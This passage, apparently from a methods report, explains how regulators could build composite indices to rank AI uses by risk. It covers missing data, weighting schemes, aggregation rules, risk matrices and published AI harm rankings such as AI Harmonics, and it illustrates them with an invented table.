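The AI Pluralism Index takes another route and publishes what it doesn't know. It rates developers on participation, inclusion, transparency and accountability, using only public evidence. Mushkani calculates three versions of each score:

1. A lower bound, which counts every unknown item as 0.
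2. A known-only score, which averages the items with evidence and ignores the rest.
3. An upper bound, which counts every unknown item as 1.

The index also reports coverage, the share of items for which there is evidence. In the pilot, OpenAI had a known-only score of 0.32 with about 40 percent coverage, and Anthropic had 0.20 with about 28 percent. Median coverage was near 18 percent. If coverage is similar across the four subjects, the full range is roughly 0.13 to 0.73 for OpenAI and 0.06 to 0.78 for Anthropic. OpenAI appears to have a clear lead on known-only scores, but the two ranges overlap almost completely. Saisana and colleagues recommend data on at least 65 percent of the indicators for each unit, and every developer in the pilot is well below that.

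Mushkani recommends the lower bound for purchasing decisions. This makes sense for an index of good practice, because a company gets no credit for what it doesn't publish. In a risk index a high score is bad, so using the lower bound would favor companies that publish less. The regulator therefore has to use the upper bound as the cautious score.

Suppose the incident count for hiring software is missing. Its other three min–max scores are 0, 1 and 0.33:

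| Treatment of the missing count | Hiring software | Medical triage |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown counts as 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Known items only | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Unknown counts as 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

The range for hiring software includes the triage score, so we can't tell from the data which ranks higher. The known-only score puts hiring software ahead because ignoring a missing value has the same effect as filling it with the average of the others, which Saisana and colleagues call shadow imputation. The known-only score is therefore not neutral. Here the average of 0.44 corresponds to 183 incidents, more than four times the true figure of 40.

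Mushkani suggests that regulators focus audits on developers with both low scores and low coverage. In a risk index, the equivalent would be a product with a high upper bound but a modest known-only score. Often the easiest response is to ask the company for the missing number.

### What a weight stands for

The simplest way to combine the normalised indicators is a weighted average. With z for the normalised values and w for weights that add up to 1, the score of AI use i is:

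s<sub>i</sub> = w<sub>1</sub>z<sub>i1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>z<sub>i2</sub> + w<sub>3</sub>z<sub>i3</sub> + w<sub>4</sub>z<sub>i4</sub>

Most people read the weights as the importance of each indicator. Kovacic's training slides, *Step 5*, list both that meaning and the trade-off between indicators, but only the trade-off is strictly correct when the index is an average. The Joint Research Centre's *Step 6* (2019) tells builders to interpret weights as how much an advantage on one indicator can offset a disadvantage on another.

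With min–max scaling and equal weights, the full range from lowest to highest value counts the same for every indicator. In the invented example, 390 incidents therefore count as much as 60 points of capability, 40 million people or three levels of vulnerability, so one level of vulnerability is equivalent to 130 incidents. Nobody chose that figure, and few officials would endorse it in writing. It also changes with the data. If the chatbots' incident count fell to 200, one level of vulnerability would be equivalent to 63 incidents, even with the same weights.

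An index builder can also choose the trade-offs first and work out the weights from them. If an official decides that one level of vulnerability should count as much as 50 incidents, outsiders can dispute the figure of 50 much more easily than a weight of 0.25.

### Ways of choosing the weights

Equal weights are the most common choice, and the arguments about them make more sense once the alternatives are on the table.

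In budget allocation, each expert on a panel divides 100 points among the indicators, and the averages become the weights. The method is quick and easy to explain. The OECD advises against using it for more than about ten or twelve indicators, because people lose track and contradict themselves. It also warns that experts may give points to whatever they think the government has neglected, even if it matters less. The choice of experts can decide the result. Security researchers might give capability 55 of the 100 points, which would put coding agents at the top, but child psychologists surely would not weight it that heavily. For the broadest categories, such as economic, social and environmental aims, the OECD thinks ordinary voters should act as the experts. Weighing a possible cyberattack against the distress of teenagers today looks like the same kind of choice.

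The analytic hierarchy process sets weights by comparing indicators in pairs. Respondents say which of two indicators is more important and by how much, on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9. Four indicators make six pairs. Three well-chosen comparisons would be enough to fix the weights, and the other three check whether the answers are consistent. If an official says that vulnerability is twice as important as incidents, and incidents twice as important as exposure, she should also say that vulnerability is four times as important as exposure. If she says three times, the method finds weights that fit all her answers as closely as possible and reports an inconsistency ratio, which should usually stay below 0.1. The number of pairs grows quickly, and California's 23 indicators would make 253.

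Principal components analysis takes the weights from the data instead of from people. It finds the combination of indicators that captures as much of the variation between units as possible, and it groups indicators that rise and fall together. The OECD notes that the resulting weights correct for overlap between indicators and don't measure their importance. A well-known index of product market regulation dropped the method for a simpler and more transparent one.

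A worse defect for a risk index is that the method gives little weight to an indicator that doesn't move with the others, and a rare but catastrophic capability could easily be such an indicator. In the invented table, capability tends to fall as the other three indicators rise, so the main component gives it the opposite sign, and a more dangerous capability would lower a product's risk score. A table long enough for the method could have the same pattern.

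The "benefit of the doubt" approach gives each unit being scored the weights that rate it most favorably. It is popular for ranking countries because no government can complain that other weights would have treated it better. In a risk index, the regulator would instead choose the weights that make each product look most dangerous.

Without limits on the weights, this method gives all four uses in the invented table the maximum score. Chatbots, hiring software and coding agents each lead at least one column. Triage leads none, but with 55 percent of the weight on capability and 45 percent on vulnerability, it scores 0.575, ahead of coding agents at 0.55 and chatbots at 0.54. The OECD warns about such ties, and in its example, the Technology Achievement Index, Finland, the United States and Sweden share first place. Limiting the weights reduces ties. Even without limits, a regulator can use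 the method to find products that no set of weights brings near the top, which are safe to leave until later.

Some weighting methods combine expert judgment with data. *The Use of Information Entropy and Expert Opinion in Maximizing the Discriminating Power of Composite Indicators* describes a method in which experts set a minimum and a maximum weight for each indicator, and an algorithm then chooses the weights within those limits that separate the units most clearly. The limits exclude weights that make no sense for the subject. But spreading the scores apart does not make the ranking more accurate, though it makes it look more decisive.

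How much the weighting method affects a unit's rank depends on where the unit stands in the ranking. The OECD applied all five approaches to its 23-country version of the technology index. Finland came first every time. Korea came second with the analytic hierarchy process and fifth with equal weights. Norway came fifth with the weights that favored it most, twelfth with equal weights and sixteenth with the analytic hierarchy process.

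### Nominal and effective weight

Depending on the data, an indicator's influence on the index can differ from its assigned weight. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) illustrates this with a university dean who rates professors on publications, teaching and administrative work. She wants all three to count equally, so she gives each a weight of one third.

Paruolo and colleagues measure an indicator's influence as the fraction by which the variance of the final scores would shrink, on average, if every item had the same value on that indicator. When the relationship between the indicator and the final score is linear, this fraction is the square of their correlation, R², which runs from 0 (no connection) to 1 (the indicator determines the score). For curved relationships they use the correlation ratio, a more general measure that equals R² when the relationship is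 linear.

Now suppose publications vary much more between professors than the other two indicators do, with a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 7, against 1 for each of the others. If the three indicators are unrelated, R² is 0.778 for publications and 0.016 for each of the others, so the dean's ranking is in effect a ranking by publications.

Z-scores repair this, because they give every indicator the same variance. They don't repair double counting. Suppose that teaching and administration have a correlation of ρ with each other, perhaps because the same conscientious people do well at both, and that publications are unrelated to either. Then:

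R²(publications) = 1 ÷ (3 + 2ρ)

R²(teaching) = R²(administration) = (1 + ρ)² ÷ (3 + 2ρ)

With ρ = 0.7, publications get 0.227, while teaching and administration get 0.657 each. Although the weights and variances are equal, teaching counts almost three times as much as publications because administration adds much of the same information to the score again. The same arithmetic applies to a risk index that combines capability, exposure and a vulnerability rating that partly measures exposure.

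Paruolo and colleagues found gaps between indicators' weights and their actual influence in well-known rankings. In the 2008 Times Higher Education Supplement university ranking, the number of students per teacher had a weight of 20 percent but only about 9 percent of the total influence. Two parts of the Sustainable Society Index had equal weights, but holding one fixed would have cut the variation in scores by 67 percent, compared with 9 percent for the other. The 2009 Human Development Index gave its four indicators weights from 11 to 33 percent, but they all had about the same influence because rich countries tend to be healthy and educated too. Paruolo and colleagues call the weights in such a case "little more than cosmetic".

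A related measure from educational testing splits the variation in the index among the indicators so that the shares add up to 100 percent. Each share is the covariance of the weighted indicator with the index, divided by the variance of the index. For the invented example, with min–max scaling and equal weights, the two measures give:

| Indicator | Nominal weight | Correlation with the index | R² | Share of variation |
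|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 25% | 0.94 | 0.88 | 56% |
| Vulnerability | 25% | 0.94 | 0.88 | 49% |
| Exposure | 25% | 0.46 | 0.21 | 24% |
| Capability | 25% | −0.54 | 0.29 | −29% |

Although capability has a quarter of the weight, products with higher capability tend to have lower overall scores. Raising a single product's capability would still raise its score, but the products in the table with dangerous abilities have few users and few incidents, so the other three indicators together outweigh capability. Paruolo and colleagues prefer R² because a share can't be negative. However, squaring the correlation hides its sign, which a regulator most needs to see here.

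Putting more weight on capability would help only slowly. If the other indicators share the remaining weight equally, capability needs about 40 percent before the index starts to rise with it. Capability and exposure also have a correlation of −0.996 in this table, so no weights can make the index rise clearly with both. The table's four rows are invented and are not evidence about real AI products, but Paruolo and colleagues found the same difficulty in real data. Four of the five indices they tried needed negative weights to reach their declared balance, and the exception was the Sustainable Society Index.

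Becker, Saisana and colleagues (2017), in *Weights and importance in composite indicators*, offer tools for finding out why an indicator's actual influence on an index differs from its intended influence. They split each indicator's influence into a part that comes from its correlation with the other indicators and a part that is its own. To find the second part, they predict the indicator from all the others and check how strongly the remainder, which the prediction misses, is related to the index. If almost all the influence comes from correlation, changing the weight will do little. They then search by computer for the weights that bring actual and intended influence as close together as possible. They see negative correlations between indicators as a conceptual problem, and they cite a case in which the advice was to leave the indicators side by side instead of aggregating them.

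That advice fits the invented table fairly well. A regulator who worries about both present harm and a future disaster might do better with two lists, one for each.

R² measures only what separates the units in one particular table. If every AI use had the highest vulnerability level, the vulnerability column would have no influence on the ranking, but that would be no reason to think vulnerability unimportant. R² is the right measure for deciding whom to inspect first, because only the differences matter for that decision, but the weights and the trade-offs behind them are better for explaining to the public what the index is about.

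### How much weight would put coding agents first

Since the weights are open to dispute, it helps to know how far they would have to move before the list changed. Let capability carry the weight w, and split the rest equally among the other three indicators. With min–max scores, the comparison between coding agents and chatbots is:

w + 0.009 × (1 − w) against 0.167w + 0.917 × (1 − w)

As the weight on capability rises from 25 percent, coding agents pass hiring software at about 32 percent, triage at 43 percent and chatbots at 52 percent. With percentile ranks, they pass chatbots at about 54 percent, so the choice of scale hardly matters here.

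The chatbots' first place is therefore fairly secure. Raising the weight on capability would displace them only if a regulator believed that capability matters more than incidents, exposure and vulnerability combined. A national security agency might believe that, but a consumer protection agency would not. Hiring software would rank first only if exposure got about 70 percent of the weight. Coding agents' last place is much less secure, because they move up once capability gets about a third of the weight, which many people would find reasonable.

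### The case for and against equal weights

*Nation-based peer assessment of Europe's Sustainable Development Goal performance* gives the usual argument for equal weights. The United Nations presents its development goals as indivisible, so ranking some above others would contradict them and let the researchers' preferences influence the result. A regulator could make a similar argument, since it has no agreed theory of how incidents trade off against capability, equal weights are easy to explain, and nobody can accuse it of tuning them to target a company it already disliked. Where the indicators are strongly correlated, as in the 2009 Human Development Index, other weights would change the results little.

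Equal weights are not neutral. The OECD observes that they can disguise the lack of any basis for a choice. They also favor whatever the builder measures with the most indicators. The index of development goals has 166 indicators, 57 of them about the environment, so the environment gets 34 percent of the weight without anyone having decided that it should. If an AI regulator added a column for mandatory incident reports beside the one for press reports, recorded harm would rise from 25 to 40 percent of the index. A builder can prevent this by grouping related indicators and weighting the groups equally, but the weights then depend on how the builder groups the indicators.

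Equal weights also set trade-offs between indicators without anyone discussing them. In the invented example, they make one vulnerability level count as much as 130 incidents, and they leave capability moving in the opposite direction from the index. Many builders use equal weights to avoid choosing weights, even though the consequences can be this large.

Equal weights across a few well-separated groups are still a sensible starting point, mainly because the alternatives have worse faults when data are poor. Weights set by expert panels depend on who was invited, and weights taken from the data depend on which indicators happen to vary. But the regulator should publish the trade-offs that the weights imply and the points at which the ranking changes, such as the 52 percent for coding agents. Companies and members of the public who disagree with the weights can then see whether their preferred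 weights would change the ranking.

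## Rules for combining the indicators

Coding agents have the highest capability score in the invented table, but they rank last when the index is a weighted average, because their small number of users and low vulnerability level offset that score. Index builders call this compensation. The OECD illustrates it with two imaginary countries, one with values of 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators and the other with 6 on all four. Both average 6. If the values measured danger, the first set could describe an AI system with one extreme hazard, and the second a system that is moderately worrying in every respect.

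An average lets a low score on one indicator offset a high score on another. Some combining rules allow less of this and others allow none, so the same table of scores can produce different rankings. The OECD concludes from the economist Kenneth Arrow's work on voting that no perfect rule can exist. A regulator has to choose a rule based on the kind of harm it wants to catch.

### Averages and products

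An average assumes that the indicators don't interact. The OECD cites laboratory experiments in which sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides, ammonia and ozone together damaged plants far more than the sum of their separate effects. AI risks may well combine like this. But in an average, raising vulnerability by one level adds the same amount to the score whether a product reaches a thousand people or forty million.

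Multiplication lets the indicators interact. The geometric mean multiplies the normalised values, each raised to the power of its weight:

s = z<sub>1</sub><sup>w<sub>1</sub></sup> × z<sub>2</sub><sup>w<sub>2</sub></sup> × z<sub>3</sub><sup>w<sub>3</sub></sup> × z<sub>4</sub><sup>w<sub>4</sub></sup>

With equal weights, the geometric mean of four indicators is the fourth root of their product. In the OECD's example, the country with uneven scores has an average of 6 but a geometric mean of only 2.14, while the country with even scores gets 6 either way. Real rankings can also change substantially. In the 23-country technology index, Korea ranks fifth with an average and sixteenth with a geometric mean, probably because its figures for the Internet and royalties are very low.

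Many builders of country rankings like this effect because high values are good there, and a country can't hide a weak area behind a strong one. In a risk index high values are bad, so low values hide an extreme hazard even more than they would in an average. The system with one extreme hazard scores 2.14, far below the 6 of the moderately worrying one. The rule also gives too little credit for reducing the worst hazard. Lowering it from 21 to 20 cuts the score by about 1 percent, but lowering another indicator from 2 to 1 would cut it by 16 percent.

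With the min–max values from the invented example, chatbots score 0.59 and everything else scores 0. Triage has the fewest incidents, hiring software has the lowest capability, and coding agents have the lowest exposure and vulnerability. Each therefore has at least one zero, which makes its whole product zero. But a min–max zero only means "lowest in this table", and here it can represent 10 million people.

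One repair is to run the scale from 0.1 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1. Triage then scores 0.38, hiring software 0.29 and coding agents 0.19. Another is to multiply the raw figures. The OECD notes that a geometric mean is the right choice for positive quantities in different units, such as kilograms and pounds. Counting people in thousands instead of millions would multiply every product by the same factor, so the ranking would not change. With the raw figures, chatbots score 42.3, hiring software 20.6, triage 16.4 and coding agents 13.8, which moves hiring software up to second place. This method treats the vulnerability levels as real quantities, which they are not.

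A builder who wants a single severe danger to dominate can take the geometric mean of safety instead, where safety is 1 − z, and subtract the result from 1:

s = 1 − (1 − z<sub>1</sub>)<sup>w<sub>1</sub></sup> × (1 − z<sub>2</sub>)<sup>w<sub>2</sub></sup> × (1 − z<sub>3</sub>)<sup>w<sub>3</sub></sup> × (1 − z<sub>4</sub>)<sup>w<sub>4</sub></sup>

Any use with the top value on at least one indicator now gets the maximum risk score. Chatbots, hiring software and coding agents therefore all score 1, while triage scores 0.46.

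California uses a simpler product, hazard times vulnerability, for its neighbourhoods. *Constructing Valid Geospatial Tools for Environmental Justice* (National Academies, 2024) describes the Federal Emergency Management Agency's National Risk Index, which multiplies a community's expected yearly loss from natural disasters by its social vulnerability and divides the result by its resilience. The loss is in dollars, so doubling it has a clear meaning.

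In the invented example, the average of incidents, capability and exposure can represent the hazard. Multiplying it by vulnerability gives chatbots 0.64, triage 0.22, hiring software 0.12 and coding agents 0. The zero again comes from min–max scaling, but coding agents would still come last if the builder divided the vulnerability levels by 5 instead. The more serious problem is that multiplying by the vulnerability of users makes sense only when the users are the likely victims. Coding agents have level 2 because their users are mostly programmers, but if someone uses an agent to break into a hospital's computers, the patients are the ones in danger.

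### The maximum and hard triggers

The maximum rule allows no compensation at all. Each product's score is its highest value on any indicator:

s = max(z<sub>1</sub>, z<sub>2</sub>, z<sub>3</sub>, z<sub>4</sub>)

When each system is scored by its highest indicator, chatbots, hiring software and coding agents tie at 1, and triage follows at 0.67. Min–max scaling makes such ties almost inevitable, because the system with the highest value on each indicator gets a 1. The rule works better on a fixed scale, where 1 might mean a level of danger the regulator considers unacceptable.

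Taking the maximum also discards everything below the highest value. A system at 0.9 on all four indicators would rank below one with a single 1 and three zeros. Triage comes last even though it is second on both capability and vulnerability.

A builder can get a score between the average and the maximum by squaring the values, averaging the squares and taking the square root. This gives chatbots 0.80, hiring software 0.53, coding agents 0.50 and triage 0.49. Squaring favours uneven profiles, so coding agents move just ahead of triage. Cubes or higher powers would bring the result closer to the maximum.

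A hard trigger overrides the index score. Suppose the regulator decides to inspect any use with a capability score of 80 or more. Coding agents, at 90, then go to the front of the queue regardless of their users, their incidents or the index's weights. The trigger uses the raw capability score, so adding a new product to the table doesn't change which existing uses meet it. Gomez and colleagues' framework for AI incidents includes hard triggers, such as one for the theft of a model's weights.

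A trigger treats systems just above and just below its cutoff differently, even if they are nearly identical. A trigger based on a capability test also needs resetting when the test changes. Triggers don't rank the systems that meet them, so if every leading model meets one, the regulator still has to choose among them.

### Letting the indicators vote

The OECD's chapter on combining rules uses material by Giuseppe Munda, who treats the indicators as voters. For each pair of products, the builder adds up the weights of the indicators on which one scores higher than the other, and splits the weight of any tied indicator between them. The final ranking is the one that agrees with the most votes, counted by weight, over all pairs.

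Comparing risks in pairs on each indicator needs no normalisation, because it only uses which of the two values is higher. It therefore works with ordinal levels and avoids the choice between min–max scaling and percentile ranks, which changed the order of triage and hiring software. The weights can also represent the importance of each indicator instead of trade-offs between indicators. The OECD advises against giving any indicator more than half the weight, because that indicator would then decide every comparison alone.

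With equal weights, chatbots rank above each of the other three uses on three of the four indicators. Hiring software also ranks above coding agents on three indicators, but triage ties with both, at two indicators each. Three of the 24 possible rankings tie for the most support, so the data don't determine the full order below first place.

Raising capability's weight to 30 percent creates a cycle in which coding agents beat triage, triage beats hiring software, and hiring software still beats coding agents. Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century. Munda's method usually resolves them by overruling the weakest majority, but here two majorities are equally weak, so two rankings still tie. A table with more products and indicators would produce fewer exact ties but take more computing, since even ten products have 3,628,800 possible rankings.

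Like percentile ranks, voting also discards the size of every difference.

The older alternative is Borda's rule, which gives points for each place in each column and adds them up. An average of percentile ranks does the same thing on a different scale. Borda's rule always produces an order or a tie, but that order can depend on products that have no chance of winning. In one OECD example, four countries score 13, 12, 11 and 6 points. Without the last country, the other three score 6, 7 and 8, so the third country moves to first. In the invented example, percentile ranks put hiring software ahead of triage, but the two would tie if the regulator removed coding agents from the table.

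### Matching the rule to the harm

The table shows the results for the min–max values with equal weights.

| Rule | Companion chatbots | Hiring software | Coding agents | Medical triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Root of averaged squares | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Geometric mean | 0.59 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hazard × vulnerability | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.22 |
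| Maximum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Majority voting | First | Second or third | Third or fourth | Second to fourth |
| Trigger at capability 80, then average | 0.73 | 0.35 | Escalated | 0.42 |

Chatbots rank first or joint first under every rule except the trigger, so a regulator can be fairly confident in that ranking. The rank of coding agents depends almost entirely on the rule.

For rare catastrophic harm, a trigger is the best choice. A system with a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing an accident that kills 10,000 people has the same expected death toll as one that kills 100 people every year. After thirty years, the second system has 3,000 recorded deaths, while the first has a 74 percent chance of having none. Averaging the indicators would count that clean record as evidence of safety and let it offset the danger, but a trigger based on the system's capability would not.

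Widespread moderate harm should be scored by adding or multiplying the indicators. A chatbot that slightly worsens many people's mental health may never reach an extreme value on any one indicator, so a maximum or a trigger could miss it. Total harm depends on how many people the product reaches and how badly it hurts each one, which is a reason to multiply the two. An average is a reasonable substitute if the data are too rough for multiplication.

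A regulator that worries about both can apply a few triggers first and rank the remaining systems by an average. In the example, coding agents would get an inspection because of their capability, and chatbots would rank first among the rest. The number of triggers has to stay small because, if four unrelated indicators each had a trigger set to flag the top 10 percent of products, about 34 percent of products would meet at least one.

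### Two federal tools without a total score

Two US federal tools combined pollution with social disadvantage in different ways, and neither produced an overall score like California's. EJScreen, from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), had 13 separate indexes, one for each type of environmental burden. Each index multiplied an area's percentile for that burden by a demographic index, which averaged the z-scores for the share of residents with low incomes and the share who are people of color (EPA, 2024).

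Z-scores are negative for areas below the national mean, so mixing these two scales meant that more pollution lowered the score in areas with a negative demographic index. EPA's example is an area in Lincoln County, Oregon, with a demographic index of −0.501. It is at the 59th percentile for closeness to Superfund sites, which are heavily contaminated places on a federal cleanup list. The product is −29.6, which puts the area at the 15th percentile nationally. If the area were at the 99th percentile for Superfund sites, the product would fall to −49.6.

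This rarely affected the top of the list, which was the part EPA used. The agency considered an area for further review if any of its 13 indexes was at or above the 80th percentile. But a better-off area had practically no chance of reaching that threshold, however polluted it was.

The American Chemistry Council, which represents chemical companies whose plants a tool like EJScreen could bring to an inspector's attention, raised a related objection. *Analysis and Evaluation of Environmental Justice Programs and Screening Tools* (2022), a study it commissioned, has a case study on indexes "driven by demographics and not environmental burden". The case study concerned an earlier version of EJScreen. EPA's 2024 formula supports the narrow point that demographics could decide the result. That doesn't make the formula a mistake, since the tool's purpose was to find places where pollution and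 disadvantage coincide.

Flagging an area when any one of 13 indexes is in the top fifth is a form of the maximum rule, and it flags more areas as indexes are added. If the 13 had been unrelated, it would have flagged about 95 percent of areas. The real share must have been much lower, because all 13 contained the same demographic index. EPA called its filter a starting point and told staff to do more analysis before making decisions. Its enforcement office used a stricter cutoff, the 90th percentile, on a second set of indexes without data on race. Keeping the indexes separate let inspectors see whether traffic or hazardous waste had put a place on the list.

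The White House used thresholds instead. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Climate and Economic Justice Screening Tool* (2024), or CEJST, labelled each census tract as disadvantaged or not. In the version that the National Academies reviewed, a tract generally qualified if it met two conditions:

- It was at or above the 90th percentile on at least one of 30 indicators, such as diesel particles or wastewater discharge.
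- It was at or above the 65th percentile for low income. For the workforce indicators, the condition was instead that more than 10 percent of adults had no high school diploma.

Tracts therefore got the same label whether they exceeded one threshold or ten, and whether they were just above a threshold or far above it. The National Academies considered this a weak measure of how burdens add up. The label hid differences between tracts. CNT, an urban research and advocacy group, found that tracts exceeding six or more thresholds were on average 52 percent Black and 62 percent low-income, compared with 19 and 42 percent for the others.

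The second condition matters most for an AI regulator that might copy this design. If the regulator escalated a product only when capability was at least 80 and user vulnerability at least 4, coding agents would fail the vulnerability condition, and no product in the invented table would qualify. Requiring both conditions makes sense for a fund meant to help poor neighbourhoods, but it would defeat the purpose of a trigger meant to catch catastrophic misuse.

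The government no longer offers either tool. Public access to CEJST through the White House ended on January 22, 2025, and EPA took EJScreen down on February 5, according to EDGI's *EPA Removes EJScreen from Its Website* (2025). Four environmental and science groups sued, but a federal judge dismissed the case for lack of standing on March 11, 2026, according to the Climate Litigation Database's entry on *Sierra Club v. EPA*. Outsiders host copies of both tools.

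EJScreen's removal also affected a rule that relied on it. In January 2026, EPA proposed to stop prioritizing public records requests made for environmental justice reasons, arguing that checking which requests qualified took too much time without the tool, according to Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker* (2026).

### Arithmetic on ordinal levels

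Averaging and multiplying also assume meaningful distances between the numbers, which nobody has established for ordinal levels such as the vulnerability ratings. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, explains that sums and products are undefined on such a scale because the numbers are just labels for categories. Any other numbers in the same order would be equally valid labels, and they can reverse a ranking. Krisper lists both 1 to 5 and the doubling series 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 as ways to number five levels:

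| AI system | Severity | Frequency | Product, levels numbered 1 to 5 | Product, levels numbered 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fifth level | First level | 5 × 1 = 5 | 16 × 1 = 16 |
| B | Third level | Second level | 3 × 2 = 6 | 4 × 2 = 8 |

System B ranks higher with one numbering, but system A scores twice as high as B with the other. Rankings by average also depend on the numbering. With levels numbered 1 to 5, a system at the fifth level on one indicator and the first on another averages 3, while a system at the fourth and third levels averages 3.5. With the doubling series (1, 2, 4, 8, 16), the first system averages 8.5 and the second averages 6.

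The best-known use of ordinal levels is the risk matrix, a grid of frequency against severity in which each cell has a rating such as low, medium or high. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10 percent. Matrices can give very different risks the same rating and can rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

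Krisper retells Cox's example of two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, or 52.5 pounds a week. The other spills 10 pounds once a week. A US military standard puts both in its highest frequency category but rates a one-ounce spill as negligible, so the leak that loses five times as much fuel gets the lower rating. A chatbot that does a little harm in each of millions of conversations could be underrated in the same way.

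Risk matrices perform worst when frequent hazards are mild and rare ones are severe. Suppose frequency always equals 0.75 minus severity, and any value above 0.5 counts as high. A hazard with severity 0.4 and frequency 0.35 gets a low rating, and its risk (frequency times severity) is 0.14. A hazard with severity 0.7 and frequency 0.05 gets a medium rating because its severity is high, but its risk is only 0.035. Every hazard rated medium in this matrix has a smaller risk than every hazard rated low. Cox calls such matrices "worse than useless" because choosing at random would give better results.

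In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) tested this on twelve infections that blood transfusions can transmit, using Canadian data. Severity and frequency had a strong negative correlation of −0.81, the condition Cox warned about. Yet the matrix ordered the real infections sensibly, and every infection rated medium had a higher risk than every one rated low. Reversals appeared only after the researchers added artificial cases from a curve fitted to the data. However, the low category was very broad, covering risks from 0.003 to 3.

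This is mild evidence in favour of matrices. The researchers' calculated risks also used severity values that they had assigned by judgement, in powers of ten. They rated HIV 10,000 times as severe as the nearly harmless TT virus, but the TT virus was so much more common that its calculated risk was 30 times that of HIV. Rating HIV more than 300,000 times as severe would reverse that order.

Vatanpour and colleagues conclude that a matrix should "inform, but not drive" decisions. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, defends matrices because they start useful discussions, make priorities somewhat more consistent and focus managers on the highest risks. These are fair reasons to use a matrix to sort many products into a few groups before anyone looks more closely, but they don't justify treating a score of 12 as worse than a score of 10.

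Krisper would replace ordinal scales with estimated ranges of real quantities, such as the number of people hurt per year, and then simulate the possible totals. That is better where data exist, but for many AI harms the ranges would be so wide that they might not separate the products. A builder can also choose the numbers for the levels deliberately. EPA's drinking water indicator gave 10 points for a violation with an immediate health impact, 5 for other health-based violations and 1 for the rest, such as a missing report. This scale makes it explicit that ten missing reports count as much as one dangerous level of nitrate.

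A builder can check whether a ranking stays the same when the levels are given different numbers. In the invented example, the average puts triage ahead of hiring software partly because triage has vulnerability level 4 and hiring software has level 3. The order would reverse only if the step from level 3 to level 4 were less than about 8 percent of the distance from level 2 to level 5. With equal steps it is 33 percent, so uncertainty about the spacing of the levels is probably not enough to change the ranking.

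## Published attempts to rank AI harms and risks

Researchers published at least three rankings of AI harms or risks in 2025 and 2026, and the top entry differs in each. Political and economic harm is first in one, discriminatory outcomes are first in another, and three risks tie for first in the third. The rankings cover different things and use different evidence, so they need not agree. But a regulator who wanted to use one would have to know how its order was determined and whether a reasonable change in method would alter it.

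### AI Harmonics

AI Harmonics ranks kinds of harm by who suffers them. Vei and colleagues used records from the AIAAIC repository. In March and April 2024, invited experts had marked the kinds of harm in these records and the groups of people affected. Their 816 annotations cover nine categories of harm and nine groups. One incident can have several annotations, and the counts include both actual and potential harms.

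Vei and colleagues then ranked the nine groups in an assumed order of severity, from the group whose harm counts least to the one whose harm counts most: artists and other creators (1), subjects (2), businesses (3), investors (4), workers (5), users (6), vulnerable groups (7), government (8) and the general public (9).

The score for a category is the area under a curve. Let f<sub>k</sub> be the share of the category's annotations that concern the group ranked k. Starting at zero, the curve moves right by f<sub>k</sub> and up by one ninth for each group in turn. Each group therefore adds a strip of width f<sub>k</sub> and average height (k − 0.5) ÷ 9. Adding the strips gives:

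AIH = (r − 0.5) ÷ 9

Here r is the average rank of the groups harmed. If half of a category's annotations concern workers (rank 5) and half concern the general public (rank 9), r is 7 and the score is 0.72. Scores can range from 0.06 to 0.94.

The table gives each category's published score, the average rank it implies, and the range of scores the category could get if the nine groups were in any other order.

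| Harm category | Score | Average rank of groups harmed | Range under any order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political and economic | 0.85 | 8.2 | 0.13–0.86 |
| Physical | 0.73 | 7.1 | 0.13–0.86 |
| Psychological | 0.73 | 7.1 | 0.19–0.80 |
| Emotional and psychological | 0.70 | 6.8 | 0.18–0.81 |
| Societal and cultural | 0.70 | 6.8 | 0.24–0.76 |
| Human rights and civil liberties | 0.67 | 6.5 | 0.21–0.78 |
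| Reputational | 0.67 | 6.5 | 0.23–0.76 |
| Autonomy | 0.53 | 5.3 | 0.19–0.80 |
| Financial and business | 0.51 | 5.1 | 0.35–0.67 |

Vei and colleagues conclude that political and physical harms need the most urgent attention. Their formula doesn't support that conclusion, because it doesn't account for how badly people were hurt. For example, a robot that kills a factory worker scores 5, while a false rumour that misleads the general public scores 9.

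The formula uses shares, so the number of incidents also cancels out. Ten incidents and 1,000 incidents get the same score if they are spread across the groups in the same way. The human rights and civil liberties category had the highest counts in the data, with 40 annotations for vulnerable groups and 39 for users, but it ties for sixth place. More harm can also lower a score. Suppose the political category had 100 annotations and researchers found 20 more, all about workers. The average rank would fall from 8.15 to about 7.6, and the score from 0.85 to 0.79.

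Vei and colleagues say the score measures how concentrated harm is, and they modelled it on the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality. But a category that hurt only artists would be as concentrated as possible and would get the lowest score. The upper end of the range in the table measures concentration better, because it puts the groups that a category hurts most often at the top. By that measure, autonomy (0.80) is more concentrated than human rights (0.78), though autonomy scores far lower in the ranking.

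The score measures which groups a kind of harm tends to reach. An index could include it alongside a count of incidents and a rating of how bad each one was. Vei and colleagues note that their method also accepts other ordered levels, such as the 1 to 5 severity ratings in the MIT AI Incident Tracker. Using those ratings would fix the factory worker problem, but the number of incidents would still cancel out of the score.

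### Tests of AI Harmonics

Vei and colleagues check their scores against the Criticality Index, a measure from cyber risk research for cases where severity has only an order. With nine groups it equals (r − 1) ÷ 8. (The formula printed in the paper gives this result only if the shares are added up from the most severe group down.) The two measures are therefore the same number on slightly different scales:

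AIH = CI × 8 ÷ 9 + 1 ÷ 18

Political harm scores 0.89 on the Criticality Index and financial harm scores 0.51, and the ranking is the same. Vei and colleagues treat the close agreement as confirmation that their measure works, but it isn't independent evidence, because the equation they derive converts one measure into the other.

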